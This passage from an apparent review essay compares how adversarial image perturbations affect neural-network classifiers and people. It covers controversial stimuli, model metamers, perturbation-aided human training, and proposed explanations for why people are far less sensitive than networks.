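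This comparison is more informative than the 50%, but it still favours people, because the researchers selected pictures that divide robust networks rather than people, and the 17 outsiders are robust networks with similar training. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual observers might have their own blind spots, which only an attack on that observer would reveal. Part of the 14-point gap may therefore come from the selection, and agreement on ordinary photographs would certainly be higher than 67.3%.

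The rise from 50% to about 67% suggests that many of the errors are specific to one network and do not occur when another is given the same picture. The remaining gap suggests that robust networks also share some errors that people do not make.

More robust networks did not match people noticeably better. Across the 17 networks, agreement with people had rank correlations of −0.31 to 0.15 with network size, accuracy on unperturbed images and accuracy under attack, and none was significant. With so few networks, a correlation would need a magnitude above about 0.48 to be significant even in a single test, so these tests could have missed a moderate relationship.

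The study included no standard networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brings networks closer to people. The CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that it does, as does a study of hearing. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, synthesised sounds for which a standard and a robust network predicted unrelated patterns of brain activity. In brain scans of six listeners, both networks predicted responses to natural sounds about equally well. For the synthesised sounds, the robust network remained accurate, while the standard network's accuracy fell almost to zero.

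The type of robustness may also matter. All 21 networks came from work on L∞ perturbations of 4 levels. In the nine-animal experiments, perturbations from networks trained on L2 changes affected people much more than those from networks trained on L∞ changes. L2-trained networks might therefore match people's judgments of controversial pictures better, but Reznik and colleagues did not test any.

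They attribute the mismatch to a limit of adversarial training. The method trains a network to give the same label to all images within 4 levels of a training photograph, but provides no direct guidance about where boundaries should lie in the much larger space between photographs. People, who learned from different and much wider experience, still classify many of the images in that space consistently.

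### Pictures a network treats as the same

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) examined what networks ignore, whereas controversial stimuli show where networks change their labels. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity as a given photograph at a chosen stage of a network, though its pixels may be quite different. The researchers make one by starting from random noise and adjusting it by gradient descent until the activity matches. Every later stage then matches too, including the label.

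If a network discards the same information as people, its metamers should still look like the object in the photograph. Feather and colleagues showed people metamers and asked them to choose among 16 categories, so chance was 6.25%. For all ten standard networks tested, people recognized metamers from later stages less often, and their accuracy was close to chance for the last stages. Many of these images looked like noise. People also struggled to recognize late-stage metamers from networks trained without labels and from networks trained on images that discourage reliance on texture.

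Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, whereas training with random noise of the same size did not have the same effect. But people recognised late-stage metamers from robust networks less well than natural photographs. Among 25 robust networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31, p = 0.099).

A network can be robust around a photograph of a dog and still fail the metamer test. It is robust around the photograph if it gives the label "dog" to every image that people cannot tell apart from the photograph. It passes the metamer test if every image that it cannot tell apart from the photograph looks like a dog to people.

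Feather and colleagues tried to show the difference with two modified versions of AlexNet. One filtered out fine detail before reducing the resolution, and the other had a first stage modelled on early visual cortex. Both resisted attacks about equally well, but the filtered version's metamers were much more recognisable. The comparison is less secure than it seemed in 2023. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) had to exclude seven networks with this kind of cortical first stage because the standard set of attacks did not work properly on them. They suspect that earlier tests overestimated the robustness of such networks.

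Other networks also failed to recognise many of the metamers that people could not identify, and human and network recognition were positively correlated across 219 network stages. Much of what a standard network is insensitive to is therefore specific to that network, rather than common to all networks and absent in people. The results for controversial stimuli agree: networks that had not been used to generate the images matched human judgements more often than the networks that had.

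People might have such peculiarities too, but nobody can compute metamers for a human brain to find out. Feather and colleagues point out that changes in training and design greatly reduced networks' peculiarities, so recognition does not inevitably produce them.

### Resistance to attack and human-like features

Two large surveys compared networks' resistance to attack with other measures of similarity to people. In the survey by Linsley and colleagues, attacks on more accurate networks less closely matched the parts of a picture that people use (correlation −0.53), but those networks also needed larger L2 perturbations to change their labels (correlation 0.70). The most accurate network had not been trained to resist attacks, but it resisted them about as well as several adversarially trained ResNets and was about 22 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet.

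Attacks on adversarially trained networks overlapped moderately with the parts of a picture that people use, but still changed the background at least as much as the object. Training networks to use the same parts as people also made them harder to attack. A ResNet50 trained this way withstood L2 perturbations about 60% as large as those an adversarially trained ResNet50 withstood, and it was more accurate on ordinary photographs.

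Hoak and colleagues asked whether networks that are more like people are harder to attack. They compared 118 networks on 106 tests of similarity to brain recordings, similarity to human behaviour and performance on engineering tasks. They then attacked each network with L∞ perturbations of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 level out of 255.

Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the differences in accuracy under attack (a correlation of about 0.36). Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest perturbation size and had no significant relationship at the larger two. Performance on engineering tasks explained up to 27%.

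Some individual tests predicted robustness much better, especially those involving texture, such as tests of shape bias and of how well a network predicts the responses of early visual cortex to textures. But with 106 tests and three perturbation sizes, the researchers had 318 correlations to choose from, so the strongest ones need confirmation on other networks. The perturbations were also far smaller than RobustBench's, because the researchers wanted sizes at which the networks would differ.

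In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared the mistakes of people and networks on pictures with ordinary distortions such as added noise, blur and reduced contrast, grouped by how difficult people found them. Vision–language models, a newer kind of network that learns from pictures paired with text, made the most consistently human-like errors, but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with one another. These distortions were not designed to expose disagreements, so a search like Reznik and colleagues' would be a harder test for the models.

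## Attempts to steer what people see and learn

Researchers can look for images that two people will disagree about by training one network to imitate each person, then searching for images on which the networks disagree. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with handwritten digits in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. Other researchers have used perturbations to teach people difficult visual categories. Both projects deliberately use human sensitivity to perturbations, so they give some idea of how far such steering can go.

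### Digits that divide people

Wei and colleagues made their images with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture emerges. They trained it on MNIST digits and added a push from one or two digit classifiers. If Denoise(xₜ) is the diffusion model's next version of image xₜ, each step becomes

xₜ₋₁ = Denoise(xₜ) − γ ∇ℓ(xₜ)

Here γ sets the strength of the guidance, and the loss ℓ measures how far the classifiers' outputs are from the researchers' targets. In "uncertainty guidance", one classifier must give two digits, such as 3 and 7, equal probability. In "controversial guidance", one classifier must assign high probability to 3 and another to 7. With the diffusion model, the images still look like handwriting, unlike many of the earlier controversial stimuli.

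The researchers also asked people whether synthetic pictures were digits, and trained another network to predict the answers. This network helped guide the search and filter out meaningless images. The final set had 20,000 images from five classifiers, half from each kind of guidance. Four hundred people recruited online each named 500 images without a time limit. The analysis kept the 246 people who got at least 70% of the check trials right.

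An image counted as a *success* if at least 80% of answers were one of the two intended digits and each digit got at least 10%. If the two digits together reached 80% but one got less than 10%, the image counted as a *bias*. All other images counted as *failures*. Successes and biases together made up nearly 80% of the images.

That 80% includes images that everyone read as the same digit, since these count as bias. The test for success is also loose. People gave 116,715 answers to 19,943 images, or about six per image, so an image counted as a success even if five people chose the first digit and only one chose the second. People disagreed at least somewhat about more than half of the images. The success rate was above 35% for the pairs 1/7, 1/2 and 4/9, but below 3% for 1/8, 2/9 and 7/8.

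The classifiers also differed in how much they influenced people. When two classifiers favoured different digits, people chose the digit favoured by either of the two convolutional networks nearly 60% of the time. The figure was about 30% for a vision transformer and for a simple fully connected network, and about 20% for logistic regression. All except logistic regression had 97% to 99% accuracy on ordinary digits, so accuracy does not explain why the convolutional networks influenced people more than the other two networks. In the 2023 experiments with photographs, perturbations from self-attention networks influenced people more than those from convolutional networks, so neither design is more influential in general.

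### A model of one person

The study started from the idea that networks and people are uncertain about the same images. Before one convolutional network was further trained on people's answers, the correlation between its uncertainty about an image and people's disagreement was only 0.08. The choice of images may have lowered this figure, because the researchers had selected ones that networks classified with uncertainty or classified differently from each other. After the further training, the correlation rose to 0.74.

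Wei and colleagues trained the network again to imitate a single person, using that person's answers mixed with other people's answers and ordinary digits. Training on the group had improved its predictions by about 20 percentage points. Training on the individual added about 5 more, and helped for 241 of the 246 people. Most of what the networks learned was therefore common to everyone, and a small part was specific to the individual.

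The steering test took place in a laboratory with 18 people in six groups of three. Pairing everyone within each group gave 18 pairs. Each person first named the digits they saw in 500 of the existing images. The researchers then tuned a network to each person and generated about 180 new images per pair, designed to make one person answer, for example, "4" and the other "9". In this test, success meant that the two people chose different target digits, even if each chose the digit meant for the other. Bias meant that both chose the same target, and failure meant that at least one chose something else.

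Compared with the first-round images, the personalised ones raised the success rate by 3 percentage points and the bias rate by 1, and lowered the failure rate by 4. Among the successes, the share in which each person gave the answer intended for them rose by 12 points. The first-round images were not made for anyone in particular, so this share should have been about 50% for them and about 62% for the personalised images. Two people picked at random will give different answers to a first-round image at most half the time, so the success rate for the personalised images was at most about 53%. Both people therefore gave their intended answers on at most about a third of the personalised images (0.53 × 0.62).

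The 12-point gain is the best evidence that the networks learned differences between individuals, because a better model of people in general could not predict who would answer "4" and who would answer "9". But those differences may not be visual. If someone tends to press "9" when in doubt, a network can learn this and make "9" that person's target. Neither answer was a mistake, because the images had no correct label.

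Wei and colleagues repeated the first stages with natural images of the nine animal classes from the earlier robust-network experiments. People disagreed about these more readily than about digits, especially over bird versus monkey, crab versus insect, and frog versus turtle. Group training improved predictions by about 4 points and individual training by about 2. The steering test used only digits.

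### Perturbations that help people learn

Perturbations made with a robust network can also push a picture towards its correct category. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) did this by raising the network's logit, or score before softmax, for the correct category under an L2 limit. In the first test, 62 people named 16 kinds of animal from photographs shown for 17 milliseconds. Accuracy rose from 75% on unaltered photographs to 84% with perturbations of size 20. Three conventional enhancement methods, including the automatic setting in Adobe Lightroom, had no significant effect, although they changed the pictures more.

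The logit also predicted which photographs people would find easy. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the photograph answered correctly had the higher logit about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

L-WISE, short for "Logit-Weighted Image Selection and Enhancement", uses both findings to train beginners. Talbot and colleagues tried it on three tasks:

- telling apart four species of moth
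- telling apart four kinds of skin lesion in dermoscopy images, which are magnified photographs of the skin
- distinguishing benign from precancerous colon tissue

In most of the experiments, random Greek names replaced the real category names, so nobody could guess from prior knowledge. Participants saw 128 training pictures and learned the correct answer after each one. They then classified 40 new pictures without feedback. The test pictures were unaltered and randomly chosen for everyone.

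The L-WISE group began with the easiest tenth of the pictures, perturbed by up to an L2 size of 8 (about 5 levels per pixel value in a 224 × 224 image). After each block of 16 pictures, the size limit halved, and harder pictures were gradually added. The last two blocks were ordinary. The control group saw random, unaltered pictures throughout. People were randomly assigned to groups, usually of about 30.

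For moths and skin lesions, further groups received only part of the method:

| Training | Moths, test accuracy | Moths, training minutes | Lesions, test accuracy | Lesions, training minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 47% | 14.0 | 38% | 13.5 |
| Enhancement, fading out | 58% | 11.8 | 45% | 13.1 |
| Enhancement, shuffled order | 53% | 15.1 | 39% | 13.3 |
| Easy pictures first, unaltered | 49% | 13.9 | 44% | 11.5 |
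| Easier pictures, unaltered, shuffled order | 58% | 12.6 | 45% | 11.0 |
| Full L-WISE | 60% | 11.1 | 47% | 10.5 |

The reported gain of 33% to 72% is the relative increase in the margin by which accuracy exceeded chance. Chance was 25% in the moth and skin lesion tasks. Moth accuracy rose by 13 percentage points, which increased the margin by 57.6%, and skin lesion accuracy rose by 9 points, which increased it by 72.3%. In the colon task, the margin grew by 33.1%, with weaker statistical support (p = 0.023). Training took 20% to 23% less time in the three tasks, although both groups saw the same number of pictures.

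Perturbations helped, but people learned about as well from easier, unaltered photographs. People trained with the full method were not significantly more accurate than those trained with fading enhancement alone or with the shuffled easier photographs. The full method's clearest extra benefit was that training took 5% to 6% less time than in the next fastest group.

Talbot and colleagues suggest that the perturbations draw attention to useful features and weaken distracting ones. One perturbation enlarged the spots on a moth's wings, and another blurred the buffalo standing behind an antelope. But enhanced images can also give learners a distorted idea of a category. Strongly enhanced pictures of benign moles tended to become smooth, uniform blobs, which hides how varied real moles are. The lesion photographs also came mostly from people with pale skin, so learners trained on enhanced versions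 might expect melanoma to look as it does on pale skin. The researchers say both problems need study before anyone uses the method to train clinicians.

In these tasks, altered pictures affected how people classified unaltered ones minutes later. No experiment on misleading perturbations has shown an effect that lasted this long. But the learners wanted to improve, received the correct answer after every picture, and were tested immediately after training. It is not known whether misleading perturbations could teach people the wrong category, or whether the benefits last for weeks.

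### The warning about a politician's photograph

Elsayed and colleagues warned in 2018 that someone might influence an election by altering a politician's photograph to make the person seem unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues wrote that their results suggested an attack could make a politician look more cat-like, but that it was still unknown whether one could change how trustworthy the politician looked. They were concerned because a weak effect on each person can still be reliable over a population, and because software can automatically target perturbations at a chosen effect on a very large scale.

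Neither team tested anything close to this scenario. Their participants chose between object categories such as cat and truck, and had to answer even when they saw no difference. No participant browsed the pictures freely, judged a person's character or returned a week later. As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether a faint perturbation can change how trustworthy a face looks.

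Researchers could run such an experiment with a network that predicts people's ratings of trustworthiness. They would perturb one copy of a portrait to raise its predicted rating and another to lower it, then ask people which copy looks more trustworthy. A second question about the same pair, such as which looks older, would show whether people simply preferred one picture.

Making a face look trustworthy may be harder than making an image look like a cat, however, because people agree less about what looks trustworthy. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes experiments that built models of faces from participants' ratings. People largely agreed about physically evident traits such as femininity and masculinity, but their idea of a trustworthy face depended on the context. A perturbation based on the average opinion might have little effect on someone who pictures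 a trustworthy face differently.

### Experiments on trust and emotion

The most closely related experiments on trust use changes much larger than a faint perturbation. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Nightingale and Farid that people rated AI-generated faces as more trustworthy than real ones. Those faces were entirely new, so the finding is weak evidence of how a small change to a real politician's portrait would affect trust.

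Making someone look trustworthy may also fail to change what other people decide. Van der Biest, Verschooren and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor’s perceived level of trustworthiness*, used deepfake technology to animate faces that looked more or less trustworthy, and validated them with 100 people. They found that people's perceptual decisions were resistant to how trustworthy an advisor looked. This null result concerns simple visual judgments, so it does not rule out an effect on votes or purchases.

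In *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media*, Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025) studied conditions closer to free viewing. They wanted to help people spend less time online by making pictures less emotionally intense. They trained a network on 20,460 images with human ratings of pleasantness and intensity, then used its predictions to edit other pictures to seem calm and neutral. This resembles a targeted attack, except that the edits could be plainly visible.

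One method adjusted overall properties such as contrast and colour, another changed the picture's style, and a third used a diffusion model that could alter the content. When 56 people rated the results, only the third method shifted the emotion they perceived without making the pictures look worse. It did so by changing expressions, adding clothing and making the people pictured look older, and it sometimes altered their apparent skin tone.

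The team then showed these pictures to 188 people in a simulated social media feed. The edits had noticeably changed how people felt about single pictures, but contrary to the team's preregistered hypotheses, total time in the feed did not differ between edited, original and greyscale pictures. An exploratory analysis found that, among people who left the feed, those who saw edited or greyscale pictures left earlier. This finding is tentative and needs testing in another study, partly because the edits may have influenced who left.

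### An average bias and a single viewer

In the 2023 study, 52% of choices followed the faintest perturbations. That average is reliable, but it does not show how strongly any one person was affected. *Individual differences in vision* (Herzog, Faggella and Garrobio, 2025) gives an example of how an average can mislead. In recordings of electrical brain activity during a masking task, individual participants had between zero and three peaks, while the average over all of them had one.

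A shift in people's choices also doesn't necessarily mean that they see something different. Elsayed and Mozer say that people still saw the original object clearly and suggest that some brain activity merely added "a hint of cat". Perturbations generated using robust networks can make a viewer report a different animal, but they are much larger. No experiment has used a faint perturbation to make a person see a different object.

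The paired-picture task also magnifies a weak signal, because the two pictures are otherwise the same. Suppose a perturbation adds s to the appeal of one option, and everything else that affects the choice varies with standard deviation σ. The share of people who choose that option is then

p = Φ(s/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A share of 52% means that s is about 0.05σ. Voters also differ in party loyalty, policy views and much else. If these made σ ten times larger, the same s would give 50.2%. In a two-candidate race that would otherwise be tied, this is a margin of 0.4 percentage points, enough to decide it. But the calculation assumes that a perturbation can target trust as well as it targets "cat", that every voter sees the photograph, and that the effect lasts until polling day. Repeated exposure might strengthen the effect or teach people to ignore it, and no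 one has measured which.

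## Why people are affected less than networks

Perturbations of 2 levels out of 255 moved people's choices between paired photographs 2 percentage points away from chance, and moved a network's choices 35 points. Researchers have proposed explanations for this gap based on the brain, the eye, how networks learn, the geometry of images and the task itself, and more than one may be right. Most can be tested because they predict conditions under which the gap should narrow.

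### Feedback in the brain

Most image classifiers are feedforward, which means that signals pass only from earlier layers to later ones. The visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than feedforward ones, as well as lateral connections between neurons at the same stage. Suppose the first wave of activity from a perturbed photograph of a cat weakly suggests a dog. Feedback from later areas to earlier ones could let the brain check that first interpretation against the details of the picture and correct it to "cat".

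In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues believed that their perturbations fooled people who saw an image only briefly but not people with time to look, and they suggested that feedback and lateral connections in the brain were the reason. They also suggested that people with unlimited time may instead be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that a search on a feedforward network does not find. In that case, feedback would change which perturbations fool people without making people harder to fool.

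If feedback removes errors, the effect of a perturbation should fade as people look for longer, but mostly it does not. The bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found in 2023 persisted when viewing time was unlimited, and Gaziv and colleagues found that the disruption caused by their robust-network perturbations hardly changed as exposure increased from 100 to 800 milliseconds. These results weaken the feedback explanation less than they seem to. Gaziv and colleagues used no mask, so the brain could go on processing a picture after it disappeared, and even the shortest exposure left time for some feedback. Many of their larger perturbations also gave the picture features of a new animal, which a closer look would confirm. And the bias found in 2023 was small, so it could be what remained of a larger bias after feedback had reduced it.

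Recordings from monkeys fit the explanation less well. Guo and colleagues counted spikes in IT cortex only between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and the recording sites were already about a tenth as sensitive as the units of a standard network. A better attack might have changed the responses more, and some fast feedback occurs within that window. Still, much of the resistance seems to be in place before slower feedback could contribute.

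Feedback can make a network more robust. Veerabadran and colleagues cite several studies in which networks with lateral connections, or with two-way connections between layers, resisted attacks better. But feedback isn't necessary, since adversarially trained ResNet50s are robust without it. Over a fixed number of steps, a recurrent network, in which signals loop back, also performs the same calculation as a deeper feedforward network that reuses its weights, so part of the gain may come from extra computation. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) similarly concluded that feedback might not be necessary for certain visual reasoning tasks that earlier researchers had suggested require it.

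### The limits of the eye

A network receives an image's exact pixel values, but a person sees only what the screen displays and the eye can detect. Zhou and Firestone argue that this difference alone may explain why the faintest perturbations don't affect people. Perturbations like the one that made a network classify a panda as a gibbon are often smaller than one brightness level, so a monitor displays the same picture with or without them. Some other attacks use pixel values that no screen can show. If a change never reaches the brain, people's failure to respond to it is not evidence of how the brain recognises objects.

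The eye can detect larger changes, but only barely. On a typical monitor, a pattern of plus and minus 2 levels on mid-grey has a contrast of about 3%. People can see broad stripes at contrasts below 1%, but they need far more contrast to see very fine detail. Much of a perturbation made to fool a standard network is fine detail.

If the eye were the main reason for the gap, a network with an eye-like first stage should be much harder to fool. Elsayed and colleagues' experiment partly tests this idea, because all ten of their networks had a retinal layer, and the search still found perturbations that fooled them. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone cites the experiment as evidence that attacks on networks start to work on people too once the networks have a human-like limit on their input. But the retinal layer was only one of several components of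 that attack, and it may have contributed little to the effect on people.

Dujmović and colleagues give two reasons why acuity cannot be the primary explanation. First, the same algorithm produced some fooling images that people could decipher and some that they could not, and there is no reason to think that the network relied on invisible details only in the second group. Second, many other attacks are plainly visible. For example, networks mislabel objects after a change of colour or pose, which suggests that they rely on features people "can see but ignore".

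Both replies count against the general claim that limited eyesight explains why people are less affected. But Zhou and Firestone had made their argument about the faintest perturbations, and fooling images and rotated objects are weak evidence about those. Two other results are more direct evidence. When Gaziv and colleagues used a standard network to make perturbations of about 20 levels, people could easily see them, but their answers hardly changed. Guo and colleagues found that IT sites in macaques responded strongly to perturbations in a range whose smallest changes people could barely detect. Macaques have eyesight similar to ours, so the signal probably gets past the human eye as well. The limits of the eye therefore explain why people ignore changes of less than one level, but little of the gap between people and networks at 2 levels and above.

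### Patterns that predict the label

Networks may respond to perturbations because the perturbations contain real information about categories, of a kind that people hardly use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this idea an exact form. They define a feature f as any rule that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks, scaled so that its mean over all images is 0 and its variance is 1. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature can be useful or robustly useful:

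Useful: E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Robustly useful: E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

The first condition means that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. The second means that it still does after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation for every image. A non-robust feature meets only the first condition. Standard training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, so it doesn't favor ears over an equally predictive pattern of faint speckles.

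Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist by training networks on pictures that look mislabelled:

1. They took a training photograph, such as one of a dog, and chose a target category, such as "cat".
2. They computed a small perturbation that made a standard network label the photograph "cat".
3. They stored the perturbed photograph under the label "cat", although it still looked like a dog.
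4. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version they chose the targets at random, so the visible object was no guide to the label. In the other, every category had a fixed target, so that every dog might become a "cat". A network that learned from the visible object would then get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10:

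| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed target | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is the set of nine animal groups that Gaziv and colleagues later used. Random guessing would score about 10% on either collection, so the new networks had learned a great deal from perturbations that look meaningless. Network designs that learned more from the perturbed pictures were also more easily fooled by perturbations made for the original network, as expected if networks share non-robust features.

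The experiment shows that non-robust features can cause adversarial errors, but Ilyas and colleagues say it does not rule out other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are really useful. If they help only with matching photographs to labels, a visual system that learns mostly without labels would gain little from acquiring them.

Crawford and colleagues separated perturbations that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks of one trained network. For each network they attacked, they trained four more copies from different random starts. They counted a perturbation as a bug if it changed the attacked network's label but left the copies' outputs almost the same. With a standard ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful perturbations at an L∞ limit of 3 levels shifted the copies' outputs less than a tenth as far as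 a real change of category would. At 8 levels, only 0.2% did.

Small changes to a picture also usually undo the effect of a bug. The researchers designed perturbations not to transfer between networks, then slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured the pictures. About 86% of the pictures returned to their original label, whereas 95% of ordinary perturbed pictures kept the target label. Networks trained on the non-transferring perturbations scored no better than chance on normal photographs. A bug in one network should not affect a person, which accounts for some of the gap between people and networks, particularly for the faintest perturbations computed on a single network.

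Non-robust features exist in the photographs, so people could in principle learn them. Ilyas and colleagues call them "incomprehensible to humans", which suggests that people do not use them at all. Dujmović and colleagues stress the differences between people and networks, but they allow these features a small role in human vision because of the 2018 results. The bias at 2 levels also suggests a small role.

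People might instead be responding to robust features, which a perturbation towards "cat" also changes slightly because nothing in the search prevents it. Ilyas and colleagues cite a finding by Goh that a network can learn a small amount from these changes alone. In a task where two pictures are otherwise the same, a slight change in a robust feature, such as the contrast along an ear-shaped edge, might be enough to produce a bias of 2 points. The 2023 data do not show whether people make weak use of non-robust features or normal use of robust ones that have barely changed. An experiment could test this by teaching people made-up category names with the relabelled pictures, then testing them on ordinary photographs. If people learned more than the slight changes in robust features allow, they would have to be using non-robust features.

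### Training data, training goals and shape

If networks pick up non-robust features because of how they learn, different training should make them respond more like people. Dujmović and colleagues describe an extreme case in which researchers added a single pixel to CIFAR-10 pictures that identified each picture's category. Networks trained on these pictures learned to use the pixel and ignored everything else. Few people would learn the category "ship" that way, but the networks' training did not penalise it.

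Veerabadran and colleagues think that even millions of photographs are a poor substitute for everyday visual experience. They cite two studies in which networks, whether convolutional or self-attention, became more robust as their training sets grew. In the survey by Linsley and colleagues, more accurate networks were harder to fool, but attacks on them matched less closely the parts of a picture that people use. Networks can apparently become more resistant without relying on the same features as people, so more data does not necessarily make them more like people.

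Classifiers are also trained only to produce labels, while people use their vision to walk, grasp things and judge distances. A pattern that only helps identify cats is therefore less useful for human vision. Veerabadran and colleagues cite work by Mao and colleagues in which networks trained on several tasks at once were harder to attack on each task. They also cite evidence that networks become more robust when they separate objects from the background or represent depth. These findings fit the idea that the broader uses of human vision make it more robust, but they come from comparisons between networks, and no experiment has changed what people use their vision for.

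Recent vision–language models are trained on more varied data and with a richer objective than older classifiers, and their errors on distorted pictures were the most human-like in the 2026 comparison by Xu and colleagues. But the two kinds of model differ in so many ways that this result cannot be attributed to any single difference, and the comparison did not include adversarial perturbations.

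Perhaps the most familiar explanation is that networks rely more on texture than on shape. Small perturbations can easily change an object's texture but not its outline, so a network that relied on shape should be harder to fool. Researchers can train such a network on pictures in which each object has the texture of something else, so that only shape predicts the label. Firestone concludes that the network could have used shape all along, but its usual training pictures never required it to.

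The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Tests of shape bias were among the better predictors of robustness in the 2025 survey by Hoak and colleagues, but discouraging networks from relying on texture did not make their late-stage metamers recognisable to people. So a network can rely on shape when shape and texture conflict and still be insensitive to much of what people see.

### Errors in noise and the distance to a wrong answer

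A geometric argument suggests that people should be far more vulnerable than they seem to be. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) notes that classifiers make some mistakes when random noise is added to a photograph. In a space with very many dimensions, even rare mistakes of this kind can mean that a misclassified image lies very close to the original.

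Imagine every possible image as a point, and suppose that a flat boundary separates the images a classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. The original photograph is at distance d from the boundary. Random noise with standard deviation σ moves the image in every direction at once, but only the movement straight towards the boundary matters. That part of the noise is a normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, so the error rate is

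μ = 1 − Φ(d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

The number of dimensions n does not appear in the formula, but it matters because the total L2 size of the noise is about σ√n, which is much larger than σ. Hardly any of that noise points toward the boundary, whereas an attacker can put the whole perturbation in that direction.

The same calculation is possible for a person. Gaziv and colleagues estimated that people can still recognise objects after random changes up to an L2 size of 30, for photographs with 150,528 pixel values on the 0–1 scale. Suppose that a person misnames 1% of the noisy versions of some photograph at that size. Then

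σ = 30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077

d = 0.077 × 2.33 ≈ 0.18

A perturbation of L2 size 0.18 would make the person misname the photograph. Spread over the whole picture, it averages about an eighth of a brightness level, and saving the picture as an ordinary image file would round most of it away.

The exact error rate hardly matters, because d would still be only 0.37 if the person made one error in a million. Yet targeted perturbations from robust networks began to work on people only at a size of about 9, which is 50 times 0.18. For a flat boundary to be that far away, the error rate in noise would have to be less than one in 10^2900.

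So either some very small changes to an image would make people misclassify it, but no search on a network has found them, or the calculation does not apply to people. The calculation rests on two doubtful assumptions.

First, the formula that predicts the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise assumes a roughly flat boundary. For several standard networks, Ford and colleagues found that the nearest errors were close to the predicted distance for most photographs. In one ImageNet example, with noise of size 31.4 and a 0.1% rate of errors towards "miniature poodle", the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246 and an attack found one at 0.189. But an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had errors farther away than predicted, and one adversarially trained digit classifier resisted small perturbations better without improving in noise. A boundary can therefore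 curve away from ordinary photographs, and people's boundaries may do the same.

Second, the errors must depend only on the image. A network meets this condition because it always gives the same answer to the same image. A person may press the wrong button, blink or be distracted, and their neurons respond differently each time. If these factors cause the 1% of errors, those errors are not evidence that any nearby image would reliably mislead the person. Experimenters could partly test this by showing people the same noisy pictures twice, because errors caused by the image should recur. They could not measure d, because finding the nearest error requires the gradient of the person's responses.

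Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that applies to a boundary of any shape. It guarantees that at least half of the noisy versions of a photograph lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the example, at least half would be within 0.18 of a picture that the person misnames. The theorem still assumes that errors depend only on the image, and it does not cover the clean photograph, which adversarial attacks usually start from.

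The argument is a good reason to doubt that people are completely immune, but it does not explain why they are affected less than networks. If anything, it makes the gap more puzzling, because people make occasional errors in noise and so should be easier to fool than they are.

### Looking like a dog and looking to be a dog

Part of the gap may come from the answers the task allows. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, and that a snakeskin shoe resembles a snake without anyone taking it for one. People distinguish between resembling something and appearing to be it, but a standard classifier does not, because its softmax probabilities have to add up to 1 over a fixed list of labels.

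If this explanation is right, people should agree with networks more when they too have to choose from a list, and experiments with fooling images found that they do. Networks should also agree with people more when they can reject every label, but the evidence for this is less favourable. The digit classifiers of Golan and colleagues could reject every label, yet the standard ones still confidently detected digits in images that looked meaningless to people.

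The lack of a "none of these" option explains networks' errors on fooling images much better than their errors on perturbed photographs. When a network labels a perturbed panda a gibbon, "panda" is one of the available labels, so the missing option cannot explain the error.

The 2023 paired task gave people almost the same question as the network by asking which picture looked more like a cat, not whether either was one. People's sensitivity became measurable, which supports Zhou and Firestone's distinction, but most of the gap in sensitivity between people and the network remained.

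### Performance and competence

Firestone's 2020 paper relates such differences to the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does in a particular test. The terms come from linguistics, where Chomsky used them to separate a speaker's knowledge of grammar from slips of the tongue and limits of memory. Psychologists who study infants use the same distinction. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, which shows that they know something about falling, even if they are too clumsy to avoid dropping their toys.

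Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

- **Give the machine human limits**, such as a retinal layer.
- **Give people the machine's limits**, such as a fixed list of labels or a very short look at the picture.
- **Fit the task to each of them**, even if they then see different pictures.

His example of the last point comes from research on small patches of photographs. People could recognise an object from a small patch, but their accuracy fell sharply when the patch shrank slightly, while networks' accuracy declined gradually. However, the researchers had chosen the patches for people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches for networks instead, the networks' accuracy fell just as sharply.

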